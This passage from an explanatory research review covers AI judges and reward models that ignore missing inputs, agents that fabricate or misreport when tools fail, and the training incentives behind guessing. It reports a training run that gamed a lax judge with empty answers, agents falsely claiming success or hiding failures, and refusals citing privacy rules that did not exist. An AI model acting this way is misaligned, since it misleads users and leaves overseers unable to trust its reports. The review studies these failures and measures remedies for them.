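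Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote did not reliably help. It lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### What a model learns from such scores

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. They were using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and it kept rewarding the model in training even after that model began to produce only short openers such as "Solution", in responses of fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). This is direct evidence that a model can learn to exploit a judge that accepts empty answers.

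Li and colleagues show a related harm that occurs without any further training. They had a vision-language model write 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. Without this selection, the vision-language model scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a benchmark of image questions. The score fell to 39.9 when the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V picked the answers, but rose to 44.5 with the corrected version. The standard reward model trained on VLFeedback raised the score to 49.0, however, so a reward model with text-only shortcuts can still be useful.

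Reward models that make better use of the prompt also seem to improve the language models trained on their scores. Mao and colleagues used reward models to choose the best and worst of a language model's answers, then trained the language model to prefer the best. Its length-adjusted win rate on a standard comparison was 40.6% with their reward model and 30.5% with an ordinary one.

Training could amplify a modest error. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with weight *β*, for moving away from the original model. In the ideal solution, a reward gap of *g* multiplies the odds between two answers by e<sup>*g*/*β*</sup>, which is about 55 when *g* = 1.2 and *β* = 0.3. A model that began with even odds between "Yes." and the paragraph would then choose the paragraph 98% of the time.

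If the reward model loses the prompt at random in 2% of cases, the paragraph's average lead in the example is 0.98 × (−0.8) + 0.02 × 1.2 = −0.76, so the one-word answer still scores higher on average. Such rare, random losses would barely affect training, but a reward model that always gives the prompt too little weight would affect it much more.

The exception is when the model in training is missing the same input as the reward model. It can then learn a separate behaviour for those cases, and the full gap of 1.2 applies. If both models are missing an image, training could favour whichever reply reads best, perhaps a fluent description over an admission that no image arrived. None of these experiments tested this inference.

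Developers might catch some of this by examining the reward model's internal representation of each answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found that answers exploiting flaws in its reward model lay far from normal answers in that representation. Measuring this distance could flag a strange answer, such as a lone colon, but may miss an ordinary answer whose question is missing.

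### Judges that lack the evidence

A judge can lack information it needs for a verdict even when it receives everything the developer intended to send. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two such gaps. The evidence may be in the state of a computer system, as when an agent reports that it has repaired a program and the judge would have to run the program to confirm it. Or the verdict may depend on a fact the judge doesn't know, such as whether a drug dose matches current prescribing information. A judge that has only the supplied text must then rely on its prior expectations, and may mark down a valid approach because it is unfamiliar.

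As a remedy, the survey proposes judges that gather evidence before they decide. Some follow fixed rules about which tool to use. Others search only when their evidence is weak, or choose each check based on the previous result. The most common tools are code execution and search.

So far, judges that gather evidence or run extra checks have not consistently outscored reward models that reason without tools. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can spot subtle errors despite differences in style, TIR-Judge, which uses tools, scored 83.7%. Three reward models that reason without tools scored between 70.4% and 73.9%, and the other four judges that gather evidence or run extra checks scored between 50.2% and 66.9%. On JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best model without tools scored 67.7%. The systems use different underlying models, so the comparison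 doesn't isolate the value of the tools. Both benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of answers, which You and colleagues note only partly capture the value of seeking evidence.

Fetching evidence takes time and money and adds new ways to fail. A judge may check the wrong claim, misread a result, or follow malicious instructions in a web page. According to You and colleagues, a verdict may look well supported despite such failures. If the search returns nothing useful, a judge that can't decline to give a verdict must still decide without the evidence. For judges that can decline, the survey recommends reporting how often they reach a decision as well as how often they are right.

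## What do AI agents report when their tools fail?

AI agents usually report a tool failure when the tool returns an explicit error. They report it much less reliably when the result looks successful but is unusable or incomplete. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, one model was never dishonest after an explicit error, but was dishonest after 19% of unusable results marked "ok". Kaynar and colleagues gave agents longer tasks and found some fabricated answers even after explicit errors, but far more after partial data.

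### One tool call, from request to reply

Suppose a user asks an agent for the balance of a bank account. Five things then happen:

1. The model writes a call that names the account tool and the account number.
2. The harness sends the call to the bank's service.
3. The service returns a result, usually some data and a status such as "ok" or "error".
4. A formatter, which is ordinary code in the tool or the harness, turns the result into text for the model.
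5. The model reads the text and writes a reply to the user.

At step 3, the service may return "ok" with a garbled balance, and a harness that checks only the status will pass it on.

Information can also be lost at step 4, after the tool has worked correctly. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes a research assistant for a historical archive in New York that holds 4,772 documents dated 1920. The search tool fetched at most 20 of them, and its formatter began the output with "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro this output and others like it. 62% of their answers went beyond what the output supported, for example by presenting the number fetched as the archive's total. None did when the formatter included the number of additional matching documents.

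Having a second model check the answer against the tool's output doesn't solve this. The models doing the checking accepted a false total all 30 times with the original wording and rejected it all 30 times with the clearer wording.

At step 5, the model may write something the result doesn't support, even when the result is clear. If the task is an action, such as making a booking, the agent may report success without having done it. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, such false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026).

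### Four ways to reply without a balance

Sethi and colleagues studied step 5. The table applies their four labels, introduced earlier, to a tool that returns "#Zx!!" as the balance.

| Reply | Value given? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The account service returned an unreadable value. | No, for a true reason | Honest report |
| I am not able to access account balances. | No, for a false reason | Unfaithful refusal |
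| The balance appears to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted. | Yes, with a warning | Hedged answer |
| The balance is $4,182.30. (Or: The balance is #Zx!!.) | Yes, with no warning | Fabrication |

Their main measure, the dishonest rate, is the share of replies that are either fabrications or unfaithful refusals.

To tell whether a refusal is unfaithful, a judge has to know what the tool is for. In 336 of the benchmark's 1,024 questions, the user asked for something outside the tool's declared purpose, so a refusal that gave this reason would be truthful. The model that judged the replies often got this wrong. A human annotator checked ten replies to such questions that the model had labelled unfaithful, and agreed with none of the labels. Sethi and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on the other 688 questions.

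Unfaithful refusals were rare there, with one in 688 replies under the main prompt and 12 under a more neutral one. They may be more common when the prompt mentions privacy. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested GPT-4o and other older models with tools that returned a success status but empty or malformed results. Adding a sentence about user privacy and data security to the prompt raised unfaithful refusals from 0.25% to 3.95%. In one, the user asked for a patient's allergies and the model refused, citing "privacy and security protocols", although no such rule existed.

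Singh also reports a much higher fabrication rate, 56.6%, but defines fabrication more broadly. If a lookup failed and the agent replied that no profile data was available for the user, Singh counted the reply as fabrication because it presented the failed lookup as a finding.

### Unusable results marked "ok"

Sethi and colleagues spread their 1,024 questions evenly over eight types of failure and 16 fictional systems, including a bank, a warehouse and a hospital. Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The model had to call the tool, and retrying always produced the same unusable result.

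Across the 688 questions, 14.10% of replies were dishonest. The table divides them by failure type, with 86 questions in each row.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the field needed | ok | 14.0% |
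| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The last two rows are signalled failures and the rest are unsignalled. Redaction alone produced 39 of the 97 dishonest replies.

The fabrication rates, including the 45.3%, count replies that repeat the unusable content as well as replies that invent a balance. A user can see that something went wrong if the reply gives the balance as "[REDACTED]", but not if it gives $4,182.30. The two highest rates are for failures that gave the model something to repeat, so users probably received a believable false value less often than 14.10% of the time. Still, the model almost never warned users about what it passed on. Only one of the 5,111 replies in the whole study was a hedged answer.

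The main prompt's instruction to rely on the tool explains only part of the dishonesty. When the instruction was removed, 10.17% of replies were still dishonest, and a stricter version led to 12.06%, slightly less than the ordinary version did.

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software library that supplies a ready-made prompt. The dishonest rate was 12.06% with the smolagents prompt, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's, and 24.67% with CrewAI's, which has the most forceful instruction to give a final answer. The differences between frameworks are approximate because the LlamaIndex and CrewAI tests used a simpler procedure and different numbers of replies. Sethi and colleagues also read the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions in any of them for what to do if a tool failed.

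In a partial repeat of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, adding the instruction to rely on the tool raised fabrication in all three models, by 6 to 17 percentage points. These three and the main model all date from 2025. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, belongs to the same family as the main model, and a human checked only 30 of its labels.

A separate study also found that agents report a problem more often when the tool signals its failure. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials of multi-step tasks with six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so the reports in the 58.8% don't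 all show that the agent had spotted the wrong value.

### Making the model declare a status

Sethi and colleagues' most effective remedy was a short addition to the prompt that required the model to write a line before answering, giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. It had to choose FAILED "whenever the tool did not return a usable value". The share of dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or from 97 replies to 6. Ninety-two replies improved and one got worse.

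Two other versions of the prompt told the model to check the result but gave it no failure status to declare. The rate was 4.51% with the version that replaced the instruction to rely on the tool, and 6.54% with the version that kept it. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. The comparison supports that, but the three instructions also differed in other ways. The successful one listed the kinds of bad result to look for, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which closely match the failures in the benchmark. The researchers tested the remedy on systems they had held back during its development, but not on new types of failure.

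The addition worked less well inside the framework prompts. It cut the dishonest rate from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI on the held-out systems, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents.

The harness can also check the status line. When the model declared FAILED, its reply was an honest report more than 99% of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated in almost half of its replies, so the harness can treat a missing line as a warning.

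In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a longer form with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. The form cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 0.8% across six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. A plain instruction to be open about failures reduced them only to 9.3%.

Neither benchmark includes a tool that works. A model that declared FAILED every time would get a perfect score on Sethi and colleagues' questions, so the results don't show how often the status line would make a model abstain when the tool had worked. Testing the same prompt on an equal number of usable results would measure this.

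### Faults in longer tasks

Kaynar and colleagues built RetryRealistic to study agents that have several tools and more than one way to finish a task. It has 30 tasks that use real files, databases and a local web server. One call in each run triggers one of nine faults, and every task has a planned workaround. Four agents, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, made 2,100 runs with a fault.

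A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known correct one. In an honest failure, the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. The last column below shows fabrications as a share of all runs that didn't end correctly.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, of runs not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
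| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 33% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
| Program exited with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 27% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |

Overall, 17.3% of runs ended in fabrication. Partial data was the worst fault for every agent. Its true effect is probably larger than 38.3%, because the fault left the result unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

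Fabrication here means any wrong or unsupported answer that the agent states as fact, including ordinary errors such as getting all the right rows but adding them up wrongly. Some of the fabrications after timeouts may be such errors, because half of all retries after a timeout succeeded.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, though the difference is modest. Fault type accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model for about 4%. Fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% of runs for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the range across fault types was not much wider. Claude Haiku 4.5 finished nearly as many tasks correctly as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated in 19.0% of its runs.

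### Accepting partial data

Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data when it first arrives, without retrying or raising a doubt, and uses it to produce its answer. One example is the $32,000 sales total described earlier, which an agent calculated from half a table.

To test whether the content of the result caused the fabrication, they changed only what the faulty call returned. The agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when it returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the message. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated at similar rates in both cases, 37% and 33%.

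This experiment is good evidence that plausible content causes fabrication. It also helps explain why Sethi and colleagues got dishonest replies only 3.5% of the time when data was cut off. In their test, the cut came before the requested balance, so the gap was visible, whereas half a sales table still looks like plausible data.

Kaynar and colleagues also looked at retries, in case agents fabricate only after repeated attempts have failed. For faults that persist, they counted how often the agent repeated a call that had visibly failed:

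| Retries | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% |

About 93% of the fabrications came from runs with at most one retry, but those runs made up 86% of the total. They included nearly all the partial-data runs, whether or not the agent fabricated, because partial data causes no visible failure to prompt a retry. Without the partial-data runs, the fabrication rate for runs with at most one retry would fall from 20.7% to about 15%. After denied access, which the agent could see, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

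The figures are therefore evidence against the idea that repeated failure drives agents to fabricate, but they don't show that retrying makes an agent honest. In this test, retrying after receiving partial data would only have returned the same data.

Reasoning in writing before acting seems to help. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data. Kraishan's results appear to conflict with this. Models built for extended reasoning reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, although they changed their next action more often.

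The two experiments compare different things. Kaynar and colleagues removed all written reasoning, whereas Kraishan's ordinary models could still reason in their replies. Kraishan also counted only problems that the agent mentioned, so a model that noticed a fault and worked around it without mentioning it would count as having missed it.

### Checking the answer against the tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which reviewed each step once an error had appeared and checked the final answer before the agent could submit it. The final check has up to four parts:

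1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
3. If the task calls for a total, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent received. This comes before any rejection under the first part, since a correct total may not appear in any output.
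4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent could revise its answer once. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Some of that gain may come from the advice during the task, not from the final check. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

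Using code for most of the check made a difference. An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

On partial data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the fourth part, the rate was 40.7%, no better than with no monitor. Answers like the $32,000 total pass because they match what the code would get by adding up the rows the agent received. The monitor's advice during the task didn't help much either, because it began only after an error, and the monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. Catching this fault would require a check that includes the number of rows the table should have.

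### Does an explicit error make an agent honest?

Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest replies in 172 questions with a signalled failure, and only two with the neutral prompt. Kaynar and colleagues found fabrication in 15.3% of runs after the system denied permission to read a file and in 13.2% after it required a login.

The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Sethi and colleagues asked for one fictional value that only one tool could supply, so after an error the model had nothing to build an answer from. In RetryRealistic, the agent could still reach other files and tables, and it might take a number from the wrong one or finish the task with a piece missing. The broader definition of fabrication and the weaker Llama models also raise the second set of figures.

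Kaynar and colleagues' test of a short honesty instruction suggests that the agents had often detected these errors, because an agent can follow an instruction to report missing data only if it has noticed that data is missing. Telling the agents to report unavailable data and never to fabricate reduced fabrication after denied permission from 15% to 6%. It did not reduce fabrication on partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%.

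The user's request can also push an agent to misreport an error it has received. In Zhu and colleagues' 100 tasks, the failure was always visible to the model. The first three models tested still falsely claimed success in 85.0% of replies when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, but almost never when the request was neutral or merely urgent. Most of the remaining false claims followed requests to conceal the failure. The requests came with different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

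When a tool returns an explicit error, the agent doesn't have to detect the failure itself. Whether it reports the failure depends on what else it could use to answer and how strongly the prompt or the user calls for an answer.

### What agents use in place of the result

Among the substitute cues, partial data has the strongest evidence, because Kaynar and colleagues changed the returned content directly and fabrication followed. Search agents behave similarly. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took 557 questions and removed the articles that answered them from a search index. The search tool still returned its best matches, and 65% of the agents' wrong answers contained a phrase copied from one of these irrelevant passages.

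Another possible cue is the expected form of the answer. A question about a balance calls for an amount of money, and a model has learned roughly what such amounts look like. This would explain an invented $4,182.30, which can't come from memory because the account is fictional. In one of Jeffries' tests, users asked for the number of a scanned page, but the tool output contained only a document number. Agents gave the wrong kind of identifier or made a similar error in 94% of answers, even when the output labelled it as a document number. Agents correctly stated in only seven of 120 answers that there was no scan number.

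In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), letting agents answer "cannot be determined" also reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. These results show that requiring a certain kind of answer makes agents more likely to give one. Agents may also draw the invented value from the required form of the answer, but this is an inference. A researcher could test it by asking for the same missing balance in yen instead of dollars and checking whether the invented amounts grew accordingly.

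When a search tool fails on a question about the real world, a model can answer from memory instead. Chandradevan and colleagues changed the search tool to return a message that it had found no reliable results when it could not answer a question. Two small Qwen3 models then declined to answer 97% of the time, up from 23%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2% of the time, up from 1.4%. Of the questions with no supporting passage, the Claude models answered 39% correctly, which they could only have done from memory, and gave wrong or hedged answers to about 43%.

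The prompt there did not forbid answering from memory, since it told agents to reply "unknown" only if they could not answer. Answering from memory becomes silent substitution when the user mistakes the answer for a search result. When Search-R1, a small model trained to search, answered wrongly after such messages, 72% of the time its reasoning reported a finding it had never received. The same can happen with live services. In *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model whose search had returned nothing answered that "5 to 7 million engineers" worked at US companies, without indicating that the figure came from memory.

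Models rarely answer from memory when a tool returns a usable result. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models tools whose results contradicted what the models had probably learned in training. Seventeen of them ignored the returned value in less than 6% of tasks, while two older Llama models ignored it in 11% and 30%. Soni did not test the same models as Chandradevan and colleagues, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that agents mostly switch to memory when the result is missing, rather than relying on memory all along.

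## Why does ordinary training not discourage this?

Ordinary training scores a model on whether its answers are right, regardless of what it based them on. If a substitute cue usually gives the right answer, a model that relies on it scores almost as well as one that uses the primary signal. Training data also rarely includes cases where the signal is missing, and most scoring gives no credit for reporting that the signal is missing. These facts explain much of what vision-language models do without an image. They also fit learned driving policies well, but they only partly explain invented tool results.

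### What ignoring the image costs

Ahmed and colleagues derive the first point for vision-language models. Let *Q* be a question, *V* its image and *A* the correct answer. The model gives *A* some probability *p*, and training lowers the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*. The loss is zero if the model is always certain and right.

The lowest loss any model can reach is H(*A*|*Q*,*V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has both the question and the image. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(*A*|*Q*), the uncertainty that remains for someone who has only the question. The difference between the two is

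H(*A*|*Q*) − H(*A*|*Q*,*V*) = I(*A*;*V*|*Q*),

which is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is given.

Suppose the question is "Is this mole suspicious?", the photograph always settles it, and the answer is "no" in 90% of the training examples. A model that uses the photograph can reach a loss of 0. The best model that ignores it gives "no" a probability of 0.9 every time, so its loss is

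−0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.325.

That is the whole penalty for ignoring the photograph. It would be 0.693 if the answers were evenly split and 0.056 if 99% were "no". Training on more examples of the same kind doesn't increase the penalty.

The penalty is still above zero in all three cases, so the best possible model uses the photograph. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows only that the two models have nearly the same loss when I(*A*;*V*|*Q*) is small, not that training produces the one that ignores the image. They suspect that training tends to produce that one, because developers usually start from a language model that already predicts text very well.

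One study tested five models on 4,751 questions from ten sources, with and without the images. The images raised accuracy by 77 points on scanned documents but by only 1 point on difficult medical questions. The models also tended to answer more readily without an image in areas where images added less. But this relation almost disappeared when multiple-choice and open-ended questions were considered separately, so it may have more to do with question format than with the value of the image.

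### What nothing in the data settles

The loss is an average over the training examples. If every example comes with the right image, the loss doesn't depend on what the model does with a blank image, the wrong image or none. Two models that behave identically on all the training data could therefore behave differently when an upload fails.

The model still has to output something. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages its answers over the images that usually accompany such a question:

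p(*a*|*q*, no image) = Σ p(*a*|*q*,*v*) × p̂(*v*|*q*),

where the sum runs over possible images *v*, and p̂(*v*|*q*) is how likely the model's training has made each image for question *q*. They assume this step and do not prove it.

In the mole example, suppose the model answers correctly whenever it has a photograph, and 90% of the photographs it associates with the question show harmless moles. Without a photograph, its probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so it answers "no". If it has instead learned from textbooks and case reports to associate the question with suspicious moles 70% of the time, the probability of "yes" is 0.7. That would fit the alarming diagnoses that Gemini-3-Pro gave for missing images.

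The averaging would also explain why the model's output doesn't mention that the photograph is missing. When a real photograph is attached, a reply that none is attached has almost no probability, so it has almost no probability in the average either.

The assumption is hard to test from answers alone. In the 90% case, a model that always ignored photographs would give the same average. The images a model associates with a question are also hard to observe, so the account can fit a bias towards disease or towards normal results equally well.

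There is better evidence that the training data do not rule out this behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions paired with their correct images. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, so by the usual measure the training worked. But when given blank or wrong images, the model answered as if the image were valid 96.4% of the time, up from 44.7% before fine-tuning.

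The original model had handled more than half of those cases properly, so something in its earlier training must have taught it to. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of that behavior, though perhaps not through averaging over images. The training answers were very short, and just instructing the original model to answer directly raised its failure rate to 89.9%, so the fine-tuned model may mainly have learned to always answer briefly.

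### Training on grey canvases

Reinforcement learning experiments show more directly what a model learns when it can earn its reward without using the image. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers each question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in this way on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They varied what came with each question during training, then tested each resulting model with the real diagrams. Accuracy before training was 17.5%.

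| With each question in training | Gain in accuracy | Share of the real-diagram gain |
|---|---|---|
| The real diagram | 23.8 points | 100% |
| A text derived from the diagram | 17.1 points | 72% |
| Nothing | 13.7 points | 57% |
| A plain grey canvas | 12.5 points | 52% |

With a larger model of 7 billion parameters, training on grey canvases recovered 78% of the gain.

The versions trained without diagrams still used diagrams when they were given them. When the researchers removed the diagrams at test time, no version gained more than 5 points over the untrained model. The training had presumably improved the models' geometry, or how they set out an answer, and they could apply that to diagrams they could already read. A developer who saw only the rising score could not tell whether the model had learned anything from the images.

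The researchers then built a task that a model can't solve from the text alone. Each image is a plot of labelled points, and a typical question asks for the *x*-coordinate of the point with the smallest *y*-coordinate. In a matching image, that point has moved sideways, so the same question has a different answer. Without the plots, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered about 0.3% of the questions correctly.

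Thirty steps of training on real plots raised the model's accuracy on new plots with 20 points from 42.5% to 74.0%. Training on grey canvases produced essentially no gain. Across four repetitions, the versions trained on real plots finished an average of 35.4 percentage points ahead of those trained on grey canvases.

A third version was trained on the real plots plus captions from which it could work out the answer. It earned its rewards just as well during training, but when tested on plots alone it had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the version without captions. In the notation above, the caption becomes part of *Q*, and I(*A*;*V*|*Q*) drops close to zero even though the image is still there. The loss argument doesn't determine which model will result from training, but this experiment suggests that a model learns much less from an image when text is enough to earn the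 reward.

Training with real images throughout does not prevent this either. In two longer runs on Geometry3K, accuracy on the geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while accuracy on a separate test of finding named points in a plot fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

Training models on tasks that require the image raises the otherwise small penalty for ignoring it, but this didn't teach the models to report when the image was missing. When Ye and colleagues replaced the test plots with grey canvases, the models trained on real plots gave default responses much like those of the untrained model, and none was correct.

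### Medical questions with and without images

A medical comparison offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions without images, and one trained on questions with images. They took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and asked each question with the right image, a blank one and a randomly chosen one.

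| Version | Accuracy, right image | Drop with blank image | Drop with random image | Answers changed by random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 13.0 points | 12.7 points | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 11.5 points | 10.5 points | 50.0% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 12.5 points | 10.0 points | 39.8% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that training with images made the model more accurate but less dependent on the image, and that 60% of its answers ignored the image. The second claim goes too far, because some answers should stay the same when a random scan replaces the original. If the question is whether the liver is normal, for example, both scans may show a normal liver. On the first claim, the drop in accuracy with a blank image hardly changed, and the overall gain in accuracy was about nine questions out of 400.

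The result on PMC-VQA is more convincing, because the version trained with images learned from questions in that dataset. Compared with the original, its accuracy there rose from 50% to 57% with the right image, but from 29% to 48% with a blank one. Much of what it learned was apparently how to answer such questions without the image. With 100 questions the figures are rough, but a 19-point rise is unlikely to be chance.

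On PathVQA, a set of questions about microscope slides, the version trained on text scored 65% with random images and 56% with the right ones. This difference is the study's most surprising result, but it may well be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from 21 points worse with the right images to 5 points better.

### Why guessing pays

Even a model that has detected a missing image may score higher by answering anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and declining earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they sampled, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

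Benchmarks only measure finished models, but reinforcement learning often trains models with similar scoring. Ye and colleagues gave half a point for a correct answer and half for the required format, and compared the five responses to each question with one another. Suppose all five use the required format, but four decline to answer and one guesses. If the guess is right, it earns 1 point and the others earn 0.5, so training makes guessing more likely. If the guess is wrong, it earns 0.5 like the others, and nothing changes.

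Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

Deducting 9 points for a wrong answer would discourage wild guesses, but not all silent substitution. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. If 99% of moles are harmless, a system that calls a mole harmless without seeing the photograph still earns 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90 points on average. The expected penalty depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, but a user who attached a photograph also expects the answer to be based on it. To discourage this substitution, the scoring would have to take into account whether the input was present.

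*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning directly controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. But a model may just learn to answer less often. *DeclineCraft* found that a small model fine-tuned to abstain was about as accurate as before on the questions it attempted, but its overall share of correct answers had fallen from 49.1% to 22.7%.

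### Reasoning training

If rewards for correct answers encourage guessing, models trained heavily to reason towards a correct answer should abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found this in the models of the time. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some are mathematics and science problems with the necessary information deleted, which is close to losing an input.

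They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, each with the ordinary model it was built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often expressed doubt, but the final answer was still definite. In a medical example from Zafar and colleagues, the version trained on text was given a chest X-ray and asked about the liver. It wrote that such an X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, then concluded that the liver appeared normal.

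Those two reasoning models are only indirect evidence about rewards, because their developers trained them to imitate written reasoning, without reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested copies of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers released after each stage of training. Abstention improved in most categories during the earlier stages and fell after the stage with verifiable rewards. But rewards are only part of the explanation, because abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model learned to imitate example answers. The researchers suggest that those examples included too few such questions.

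Newer studies have found the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained, which the paper attributes to the reasoning training. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested vision-language models on instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object was missing, but in only 2.6% of cases where the instruction could refer to several objects. Raising the reasoning level of GPT 5.4 made it abstain less. Neither study covers the models that the leading companies released in late 2026.

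### Tool failures and driving

The loss argument applies to any input *V*, not just images, and *Q* can be whatever other information the model has. The argument matters most when *Q* already predicts the answer well.

A bank balance, however, can't be predicted from the question, so training would heavily penalize a model for ignoring the tool's result. This fits Soni's finding that models rarely ignore a usable result. Ordinary scoring also gives little reward for an invented balance, though it doesn't penalize one. Kalai and colleagues note an exception: when a language model does the scoring, it may sometimes accept a confident wrong answer.

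Gaps in the training data explain tool failures better. Agents' training data probably includes many explicit errors, such as timeouts, and sensible responses to them. It may include far fewer results that are marked "ok" but contain garbled text such as "#Zx!!". That would explain why agents report explicit errors much more reliably, but developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can't check.

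A model may already know the answer to a question about the real world. When it does, a search result does little to reduce the training loss, so the model can do well in training without depending on it. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search fails.

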